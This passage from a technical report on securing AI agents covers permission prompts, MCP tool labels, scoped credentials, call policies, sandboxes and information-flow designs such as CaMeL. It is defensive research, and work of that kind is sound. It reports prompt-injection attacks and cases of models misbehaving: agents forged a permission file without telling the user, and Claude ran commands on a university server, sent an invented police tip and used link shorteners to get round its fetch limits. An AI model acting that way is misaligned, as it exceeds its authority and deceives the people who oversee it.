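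The most extensive evidence concerns whether users pay attention to prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, because most calls are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny. But users can also reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

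Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it offers an automated alternative, but the effect is too large to dismiss. Fatigue from earlier prompts can't fully explain the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

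Smaller studies also found that people pay little attention. In the ConLeash study, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed anything odd when the sole warning was a notice at the start, compared with 20.0% when a reminder appeared beside every reply and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the work. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall. The participants were also judging the agent's work, not answering approval prompts.

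The last premise, that users have a usable alternative, often fails as well. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Some users in the file-handling reports turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. These products may have changed since, but there is little reason to blame users for turning prompts off when the only alternative is to answer hundreds.

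The argument is strongest when Ana approves a single clear prompt that shows the contract and a stranger's address. It is weak when she approves her sixtieth prompt of the day and it shows only a tool's name. The host's maker decides what prompts show, how often they appear and what other options the user has, and therefore keeps much of the responsibility.

### Tool annotations

To ask users for approval less often, a host needs to know which tool calls matter enough to require it. Servers can help by attaching annotations, which are labels that describe a tool's behaviour. MCP has had four yes-or-no annotations since March 2025, all officially defined as hints.

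| Label | What "true" indicates | Default | How a host might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Warn the user if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after an error if true |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True | Treat its output as untrusted if true |

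The defaults are deliberately cautious. The host should assume that an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that the tool interacts with external entities. However, according to a March 2026 Model Context Protocol article, many servers omit the labels, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A host can't rely on labels from an unknown server because the server's maker writes them. A malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. When the project first discussed these labels, called annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The project kept annotations but left each host to decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most hosts treat installing a server as a sign of trust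 and make no further distinction.

The labels can still inform a policy. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their labels, so its host could approve read-only tools automatically and block tools that deal with outsiders once a session has read private data. Even an unknown server's label is useful if it makes the host more careful, since a false "destructive" label only causes an unnecessary prompt. Relying on a false "read-only" label could make the host skip a prompt that was needed.

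### Proposed labels for sensitivity and outside communication

The four labels are poorly suited to identifying the lethal trifecta. None shows whether a tool reads private data. `openWorldHint` shows that a tool deals with outsiders, but not whether it brings in their text, sends them data, or both.

By March 2026, developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features. The most relevant, SEP-1913, comes from developers at GitHub and OpenAI. A November 2025 summary of it on the page for *SEP-1862* lists labels for sensitive data, private data, outside sources and suspected malicious activity. These labels would apply to tools, results and single items within a result, so a mail search could return one message marked as private and another as coming from outside. The labels would stay with the data as the agent worked. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (posting as kapil8811)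 submitted experimental code in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* that also lets servers declare where a tool's input and output go.

SEP-1862 deals with tools that can do several things. A file tool that can both read and delete must always be labeled destructive, even when the agent is only using it to read. Under the proposal, the client would send the server the arguments before calling the tool and get back labels for that particular call.

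None of this is part of MCP yet. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists both proposals as drafts, and the group it sets up can only make recommendations. Neither appears in MCP's index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries from as late as October. The MCP roadmap of 16 November doesn't include risk labels for tools among its priorities for the March 2027 release, although it allows for unlisted work. Even if the project adopts the labels, a dishonest server could still falsify them.

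### When a server changes its tools

When Ana approves a tool, she consents to the tool as it is at that time. The Model Context Protocol tools page allows a server's set of tools to change over time. Servers that support change notices SHOULD send them to subscribed clients, but a malicious server could fail to do so. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the protocol also has no mechanism to force a host to ask for approval again. If the host recorded only the tool's name, it will apply Ana's old approval to the new version.

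The fingerprint check that Invariant Labs recommended would catch such a change, and the host could then withhold the tool until Ana approves it again. The fingerprint should cover the whole definition, including the descriptions of individual arguments, because the model reads those too. The host also has to compare fingerprints before it puts the new text into the model's context. In the WhatsApp test, the agent never called the malicious tool, so a check at the time of the call would never have run.

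This adds prompts, most of them for harmless changes such as a corrected spelling. Ana may approve them out of habit, as people do with other prompts. A host could show fewer prompts by letting a company's administrators review each update once for everyone. The host also can't detect when a server changes its code but keeps the same definition, because the host never sees that code.

### How often to ask

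| Approach | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | The user can stop any call | Time, interruptions and habitual approval |
| Ask about consequential calls | Fewer prompts, so more time for each | The user never sees a call that the host misjudges |
| Automated approval | Few interruptions, and no fatigue | Errors, and decisions that are hard to inspect |

At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes if each gave a short description and 55 minutes if each stated the consequence. Five of the longer prompts would take less than three minutes. A host that asks rarely can therefore show much more in each prompt without taking much of the user's time.

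The host then has to choose which five calls to ask about. For Ana, it might ask before sending anything to a person she hasn't named, but not before opening the page she requested. Simple categories can mislead, since even a read-only web request can leak data. Hosts can also reduce the number of consequential calls by running code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do less damage.

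Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example, and notes that plans give users more information than the single raw command shown in most prompts. The agent usually writes its plan before it reads any outside text, so approving the plan protects the user only if the host then checks that each call stays within it.

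Automated approval lets software decide instead of the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records its general release in July. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, as do calls that the user's narrower rules allow. A language-model classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so text planted in those results can't reach it directly. If it blocks a call, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

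In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which used different material, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history.

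Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode, in tests by Trajectory Labs. This is weak evidence that auto mode itself blocks injections, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off.

Li, Khabra and colleagues tested auto mode on a different question, whether a call went beyond what the user had already authorised. In 50 recorded sessions from six developers, they counted 291 such calls. Auto mode caught 6, ConLeash caught 278, and a standing "Always Allow" caught none. The test favours ConLeash, which they designed to detect such calls, and users would probably have approved many of them. But in one session, auto mode let an agent with permission to work in one project delete a folder in another, which a user would want to know about beforehand.

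Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding. In late October 2026, Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps, where the calls are more like those of Ana's assistant, and the published error rates may not apply there. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its experiment, however, the testers refused only 6 of the dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review could add much more than that only if the prompt gave people a better chance of spotting the problem.

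## Limiting what an agent can reach

A model may follow planted text, and a user may approve the resulting tool call without reading it. The harm then depends on what the agent can reach. A host can limit that reach in advance by giving the agent less authority and isolating the computer and network it works on. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement, but someone has to set them correctly.

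### Whose access the agent uses

Companies often connect an agent to their systems through a service account, a single login that belongs to the software. Every user's requests go through this account, so it needs access to everything any user might request. An agent with such an account could show an ordinary employee everyone's salaries, as in Siu and colleagues' example. If the agent used the employee's own token, the personnel database would deny the request, and its log would record whose access the agent had used. Using Ana's own token would not make her contract any safer, because she is allowed to read and send it.

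Protecting the contract requires giving the agent credentials that cover less than Ana's full access. For each task, the host can request a credential that covers only what the task needs and expires soon afterwards. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that works this way. In one scenario, the system gave an agent only the four permissions its task required, instead of all eight it would otherwise have had throughout.

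Giving a credential a short lifetime helps mainly if someone steals it. Planted text usually takes effect while the agent is working and the credential is still valid. In another scenario, a simplified system that limited only the credential's lifetime and the number of calls let eight calls through before reaching the call limit. The full system, which also checked what each call would do, blocked all three malicious calls and let the agent finish its task.

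### Taking the customer's identity from the login

Baig and colleagues argue against letting the model specify the customer. They work with hotel software in which each hotel is a customer, or "tenant". Their tool for listing reservations takes dates and a reservation status but no hotel number. The server reads the hotel from the user's signed login token and restricts every database query to that hotel.

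The 373 trials compared three versions of the tool. The user had access to three hotels but was working on one. In the trials below, the user asked for another hotel's figures for an ordinary business reason, to compare properties.

| Version | Trials in which the agent got the other hotel's data |
|---|---|
| The model names the hotel, and the server checks the user's access | 26 of 41 |
| The tool has no hotel argument | 12 of 56, none of them through the tool |
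| As in the first version, with an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data | 0 of 33 |

It is debatable whether the 26 cases were leaks, since the user was entitled to the data and had asked for it. The trials with injected instructions are clearer. Some of these instructions were made to look like a system directive, and others were in a guest's note that the tool returned. The first version leaked data in 46 of 132 such trials, and the other two in none of 108.

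Removing the argument may still be necessary, even though the instruction worked in all 33 trials. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and it depends on the model. Three versions of GPT-5.6 refused every improper request even without the instruction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every fake system directive.

In the 12 failures, the agent forged its record of the permitted hotel. Gemini did this in 11 of 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in one of 13, and none of these agents told the user. The experiment kept the record in an ordinary file. Seven of the agents changed the file they had been given, and the researchers' first detector missed all seven because it looked only for the use of a different file. The live system keeps the permitted hotels in a signed token, and in tests it rejected a token that had been changed to allow more hotels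 but not signed again.

The design guarantees only that an agent stays within everything the user is entitled to access, and the 26 disclosures in the first version would not have violated that guarantee. The second version did better because the session covered a single hotel. A manager of 40 hotels whose token lists all 40 would still be exposed if the agent could choose among them, which the design allows when a task requires it. To prevent this, the company would have to issue a token for only the hotel the manager is working on.

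Even this fairly simple rule was hard to implement. During development, the code that read the tokens accepted digits from other scripts, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. One way of checking rows against a set of permitted hotels slowed queries by a factor of 57. A different query avoided this slowdown if the database had an index on the hotel number.

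### Rules for each tool call

An agent can be logged in correctly and still make a call that should be blocked. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call against rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. Ordinary code applies these rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes Progent's rules, starting from the user's request. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first rules allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes new rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to send the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

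The planted text might also mislead the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that answers logical questions, to check whether a new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. A policy that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but one that adds permissions needs approval. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, which would spare users many prompts. The remaining decisions may still be hard because the legitimate request for more access and the malicious one both arrived by email.

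With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers approved every added permission in this test to imitate a careless user, so the reduction was due entirely to the rules the model wrote. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each addition, no attacks succeeded.

AgentCap, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, relies on a policy that developers write in advance. Suppose an agent wants to pay a bill under the paper's example policy for a bank. AgentCap checks that:

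- the agent has declared a permitted purpose, such as paying a bill
- the recipient appears in the user's request or another source that the policy trusts
- the agent has already looked up the account balance in this session
- the payment wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions
- the agent's trust score, which falls after each refused call, is high enough

If the call passes, AgentCap issues a signed token for one payment within 30 seconds. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the MCP server. The token is roughly a capability in Hardy's sense, but the agent can get one for any call that satisfies the policy, so protection against injections comes mostly from the policy. The token matters more when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent's token can never permit more than the first's.

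The declared purpose is a weak check because the model supplies it. The check on the recipient is much stronger and is a simple form of data labelling.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of injection attacks.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with | Loss on ordinary tasks |
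|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% | 2.0 points |

The largest loss, 7.2 points, amounts to about seven of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. A company might accept that loss for an agent that makes payments, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

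The trust score could make an honest mistake more disruptive. It starts at 0.8, which is also the minimum for payments in the example policy. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, so one honest mistake would lower it to 0.56. Each normal call closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could pay anyone again. A developer could choose more lenient settings, but the agent could then make more attempts before losing its permissions.

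The security results are promising but come from single runs with fixed attacks, and neither model is current. The researchers also wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks. They finalized the policies before the test and included no rules against particular attacks, so the comparison with the unprotected agent is fair. But a company can't read its employees' requests in advance, so its policies would probably fit their work less well.

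AgentCap had the same advantage in the comparison with Progent, because its rules came from people who knew the tasks beforehand, while a model had to write Progent's rules during each task. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's test with GPT-4o, the two systems stopped about the same share of attacks, but Progent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks and AgentCap 78.4%. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate calls because the model hadn't anticipated the arguments. This is a real drawback, though Shi and colleagues found much less of it in their own tests.

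### Why policies are hard to write

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. If a model updates the policies instead, a malicious tool result may lead it to relax them. Progent's approval step prevents this only if the person asked to approve the change refuses.

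AgentCap's example policies contained mistakes. Its analysis tool found that nobody could use the permission to delete a customer, because one rule required another permission first and a second rule forbade holding both. The researchers then corrected a similar pattern in the banking policy. Users are likely to notice such mistakes because they block legitimate work, but a rule that allows too much may cause no trouble until an attack.

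Some attacks got past AgentCap with GPT-4o because the policy hadn't marked an argument as sensitive, or hadn't marked the field that contained the planted value as untrusted. Others only changed the agent's written answer, which neither AgentCap nor Progent is designed to prevent.

### Isolating files and the network

Rules about tool calls are less useful when the tool is a command line, because one permitted command can start a script that does many other things. The operating system has to limit what the script can do by running it in a sandbox that can reach only some files and network connections. The NSA recommends sandboxing each tool with existing features such as AppContainers on Windows or AppArmor and SELinux on Linux, and denying MCP servers access to any files or internal networks they don't need. These restrictions also limit the damage if an attacker takes over a server through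 an ordinary bug.

Isolating files isn't enough to prevent leaks if the agent has unrestricted network access. Suppose a coding agent can read only one project folder but can connect to any website. The user's personal files are safe, but the agent can send everything in the folder to an outsider, including any passwords a developer left there. The folder has to contain the data the agent needs, so better file isolation can't remove this risk.

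Limiting an agent's network access isn't enough if its access to files is unrestricted. An agent that can connect only to a code-hosting site could still read the user's login keys from elsewhere on the computer and put them in a public post on that site. It could also change a file that another program uses, as in the Windsurf case. If the agent can edit the file that lists permitted network destinations, it can add more.

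The NSA recommends routing all outgoing connections through a filtering proxy, a program that permits only listed web addresses and request methods. Reading a page and submitting a form usually use different methods, so a proxy could allow one and block the other. The agency also suggests grouping tools by how sensitive their data is, so that a public weather service and a set of health records don't share an environment. For private data, it prefers an MCP server that runs locally.

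The sandbox usually doesn't cover the window where the user reads the agent's reply. Images in the reply load over the user's own connection, so the agent's proxy never receives the request. The interface therefore needs its own limits. The safest option is to load no outside images or link previews and to show a link's full address before the user opens it. A list of permitted image sites is more convenient but less safe. Microsoft had such a list for Copilot, and the EchoLeak researchers still got data out through an image.

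### Permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations controls which services receive data, but not which people can read it there. A proxy that allowed connections only to GitHub would not have stopped the leak in the GitHub demonstration, because the agent both read the private details and published them on GitHub. Similarly, an agent that can use a mail service can write to any of that service's users.

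A more detailed list could permit changes to one repository but not another. To enforce it, the proxy would have to read the contents of encrypted connections, which would also give it access to passwords and private data. The host can more easily check the repository's name before sending the call, while the name is still an unencrypted argument.

A list of permitted sites gives no protection against an attacker who owns one of them, even if the agent can only read pages on that site.

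### Anthropic's experience with sandboxes

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on a search of recent internal tests for models that had escaped their sandboxes. In tests that used Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the company found no model that had broken through to forbidden outside systems. It did find that models had made use of wrong settings in several sandboxes, but without compromising anything outside.

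Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, built by an outside partner, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic found three of these incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The fourth was in transcripts that the scan missed. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found no other cases as serious. The search deliberately included many runs that had nothing to do with hacking, so four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate for sandboxes.

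The incidents are better evidence of one particular mistake, assuming that a network limit works because someone intended to set it. An operator can check the limit before each run by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox. Anthropic has also added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

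### Unintended actions without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its limits when nobody has planted any instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude doing so on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server, queried a state agency's database without paying the fee, and sent an invented tip through a police department's online form. Claude also used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own page-fetching tool.

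Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the four cybersecurity incidents. It doesn't say how many cases there were or how many runs it examined, so outsiders can't estimate how often such cases occur.

Some of the same limits would have helped here, although none of this was a confused deputy failure or exfiltration as defined in this report, because no outsider chose the actions and the reported harm wasn't a leak. A proxy that blocked form submissions would probably have stopped the police tip. The link shorteners show why a host should check a request's final address as well as the one the model supplied. That check also helped in Lan and colleagues' tests.

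These limits would also have interfered with the tests. Anthropic had given Claude internet access in some of them to measure how well it did real tasks, and testers can't check whether a model fills in forms correctly if it can't submit them. According to Rijo, Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, but that is weak evidence that they would block cases nobody has seen yet.

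Switching off the agent's internet access was the safest response. A company can do that for a test, but not for long with an assistant that employees use to read web pages.

### Ana's permissions before and after

Suppose Ana wants to compare the supplier's new prices with her contract with a rival supplier and send the comparison to her colleague Maria. The task needs private data, an outside page and a way to send messages, so the host can't remove any of the three, but it can make each much narrower.

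| Permission | Before | For this task |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read the whole mailbox | None |
| Documents | Read every file Ana can open | Read the rival's contract |
| Web | Open any address | Open the supplier's price page, before reading the contract |
| Messages | Write to anyone in Ana's name | Send one message, to Maria |
| Replies to Ana | Load outside images and link previews | Load neither |
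| Duration | Until Ana disconnects her accounts | Ten minutes |

The order matters because the supplier's site is a permitted destination, and the supplier would like to know its rival's prices. If the assistant could still open pages on that site after reading the contract, planted text could lead it to put those prices in the address of a request. Closing web access first prevents this, but the text could still distort the comparison or make the assistant tell Maria more about the contract than she needs to know.

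Somebody has to tell the host which file and which colleague the task involves. If the host lets a model infer them from Ana's request, the model may choose wrongly. Ana could instead pick the contract in a file window, which takes a few seconds. Her choice would both identify the file and grant access to it, so the host would need no separate approval prompt. Hardy wanted the compiler's users to do much the same with their debugging files.

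If the document service offers only tokens that cover all of Ana's files, the host has to keep the broad token and enforce the one-file limit in its own code, where a bug could expose them all. A narrow token from the service would be safer.

For other tasks, Ana can't name what the assistant will need. If she asks it to find out why an order is late, the answer might be in any of her messages or files, or on a courier's website. A policy that allows all of these is close to the permissions she started with, and requiring her approval for each addition brings back the prompts that people approve without reading. The host could still let the assistant read widely while giving it no way to write to anyone, and have Ana send the answer herself. The assistant would have to ask her for the tracking number before the host contacted the courier's website, so that the host could look it up without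 giving the site anything else.

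## Tracking where data came from before a tool runs

Narrow permissions work when Ana knows in advance what a task needs. When she doesn't, as with the late order, the host can leave the assistant's access fairly broad and check at each tool call where the data came from and where it is going. This approach, called information-flow control, comes from 1970s computer security. Software labels the data, and ordinary code, rather than the model, uses the labels to decide whether a call may run.

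### Labels and the rule

Each value, such as a file or one field of an email, carries two labels. One lists the people who may read it, and the other records whether its source is trusted. A value made from several others may be read only by people who may read all of them, and it counts as trusted only if all of them are trusted. For example, if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

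Let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. If z draws on x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

and z is trusted only if x and y both are. For a call that sends data d to a set of recipients P, the rule is

allow the call only if P ⊆ R(d) and the action is trusted.

The action here means the choice of tool and recipients, and it is trusted if no untrusted text influenced that choice. The content of the message may still be untrusted, because otherwise the assistant could never send anyone a summary of a web page. The two conditions roughly match what Siu and colleagues call data isolation and source authorization.

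### Ana's price comparison

Ana again asks the assistant to compare the supplier's new prices with the rival's contract and send the result to Maria. Suppose only Ana and Maria have permission to open the contract.

| Value | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Supplier's price page | Anyone | No |
| Rival's contract | Ana and Maria | No, because the rival drafted it |
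| Comparison of the two | Ana and Maria | No |

The assistant requests a tool call to send the comparison to Maria. The host allows the call because Maria has permission to read the comparison and Ana's request determined both the tool and the recipient.

Suppose text on the supplier's page leads the assistant to request another page on the same site, with the rival's prices in the address. The request would send those prices to the supplier, who is not allowed to read the contract, and the supplier's text prompted it. The call fails both conditions, so the host blocks it.

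Each condition also catches mistakes or attacks that the other misses. If the page leads the assistant to send Maria a false instruction, Maria is allowed to read it, but Ana didn't choose to send it. If the model picks the wrong Maria on its own, no outsider chose the action, but that Maria isn't allowed to read the contract.

Applied strictly, the rule would also block things Ana wants. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it. If the rival had emailed the contract to Ana, Maria would not be among the permitted readers, so the assistant couldn't forward it to her. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore require only one of the two conditions for tools that send data out. If Ana herself asks to send a file to someone, they treat that as her decision to share it. However, this looser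 rule would let the contract go to the wrong Maria.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

To apply the rule, the host has to determine whose text influenced the action. In an ordinary agent, every call made after the assistant opens the supplier's page would count as untrusted, even the one Ana asked for, because the page may have influenced it.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed avoiding this problem by using two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without receiving their contents.

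This protects the plan but not the data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model's plan is still correct, but the document goes to a stranger.

### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, released in 2025, adds labels to this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, both describe how it works. For Ana's task, the steps would be:

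1. The privileged model receives Ana's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, before anything opens the page or the contract.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It makes the tool calls and stores each result in a variable, labelled with its source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model receives the page and the contract and writes the comparison. It can't call a tool, so planted text can change only what the comparison says.
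4. The interpreter gives the comparison the labels of everything it came from.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that checks the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

A simplified plan might look like this:

```
page = open_page(price_page)
contract = read_document(rival_contract)
comparison = ask_quarantined_model("Compare the prices", page, contract)
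send_message("Maria", comparison)
```

In Bob's case, the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. A policy can require a trusted recipient, and the host can ask the user about any other address.

CaMeL's developers call the labels "capabilities". Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which work as keys, these record a value's history, much like the provenance labels that Rajani and colleagues tested. The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model never receives the contract. Reading text is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be smaller and run on Ana's own computer.

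### CaMeL's results and costs

Almost no attacks have succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks it completes varies widely. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reproduces the developers' figures for two models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports results from its own run of the released code.

| Evaluation | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
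|---|---|---|
| Developers' figures, o4-mini | 1 of 963 | 63% to 81%, depending on the setting |
| Developers' figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 49% to 54%, but 1% for travel |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30%, with no attack present |

*SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own test set-up, which may partly explain the lower completion rate. Gemini's travel result is not enough to judge the design, since o4-mini completed 74% of the same kind of task.

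Much of the loss comes from the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Across the four models, CaMeL completed 61 of 84 tasks without policies and only 20 with them. In such tests, a task usually fails if a policy blocks a necessary call. A real host could ask the user instead, though this would add another prompt.

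Separating the two models lowers task success even without policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to every agent in a system where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's result before any result exists. To make this workable, the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format.

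In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. A company that relied on this test alone would have little reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks for either model. The case for CaMeL depends on attacks the test doesn't include. Adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that stopped every fixed attack, but CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on how an attacker words the planted text.

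With GPT-4o, CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a graphical interface. In that version, the planner cost $3.90 for 17 tasks, or about 23 cents each, and extra checks by other models added more to the cost than any other part of the design.

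### Six design patterns

Many products don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

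| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never receives their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads outside text | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
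| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside text only through named variables | The values of the variables |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The host removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The initial choice of action, if it is in the prompt |

In the example for two of the patterns, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a second email, because the assistant committed to sending one email, to the boss, before it read the calendar. The planted text can still change the email's contents.

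A customer-service agent that only links to an order or a settings page can use the action selector and needs no labels. Ana's price comparison needs at least a fixed plan. An agent needs labels when outside text can change a value that determines where private data goes, such as Bob's address.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop but hides any tool result that is less trusted than the planner's context. The software stores the result and gives the planner a variable name instead. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but then its whole context counts as untrusted, and the rules block most consequential actions from then on. A CaMeL planner can't read the text because it finishes writing its program before any tool runs.

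On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and enforcing the rules as well reduced it to zero. The next table shows the share of user tasks each version completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
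| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

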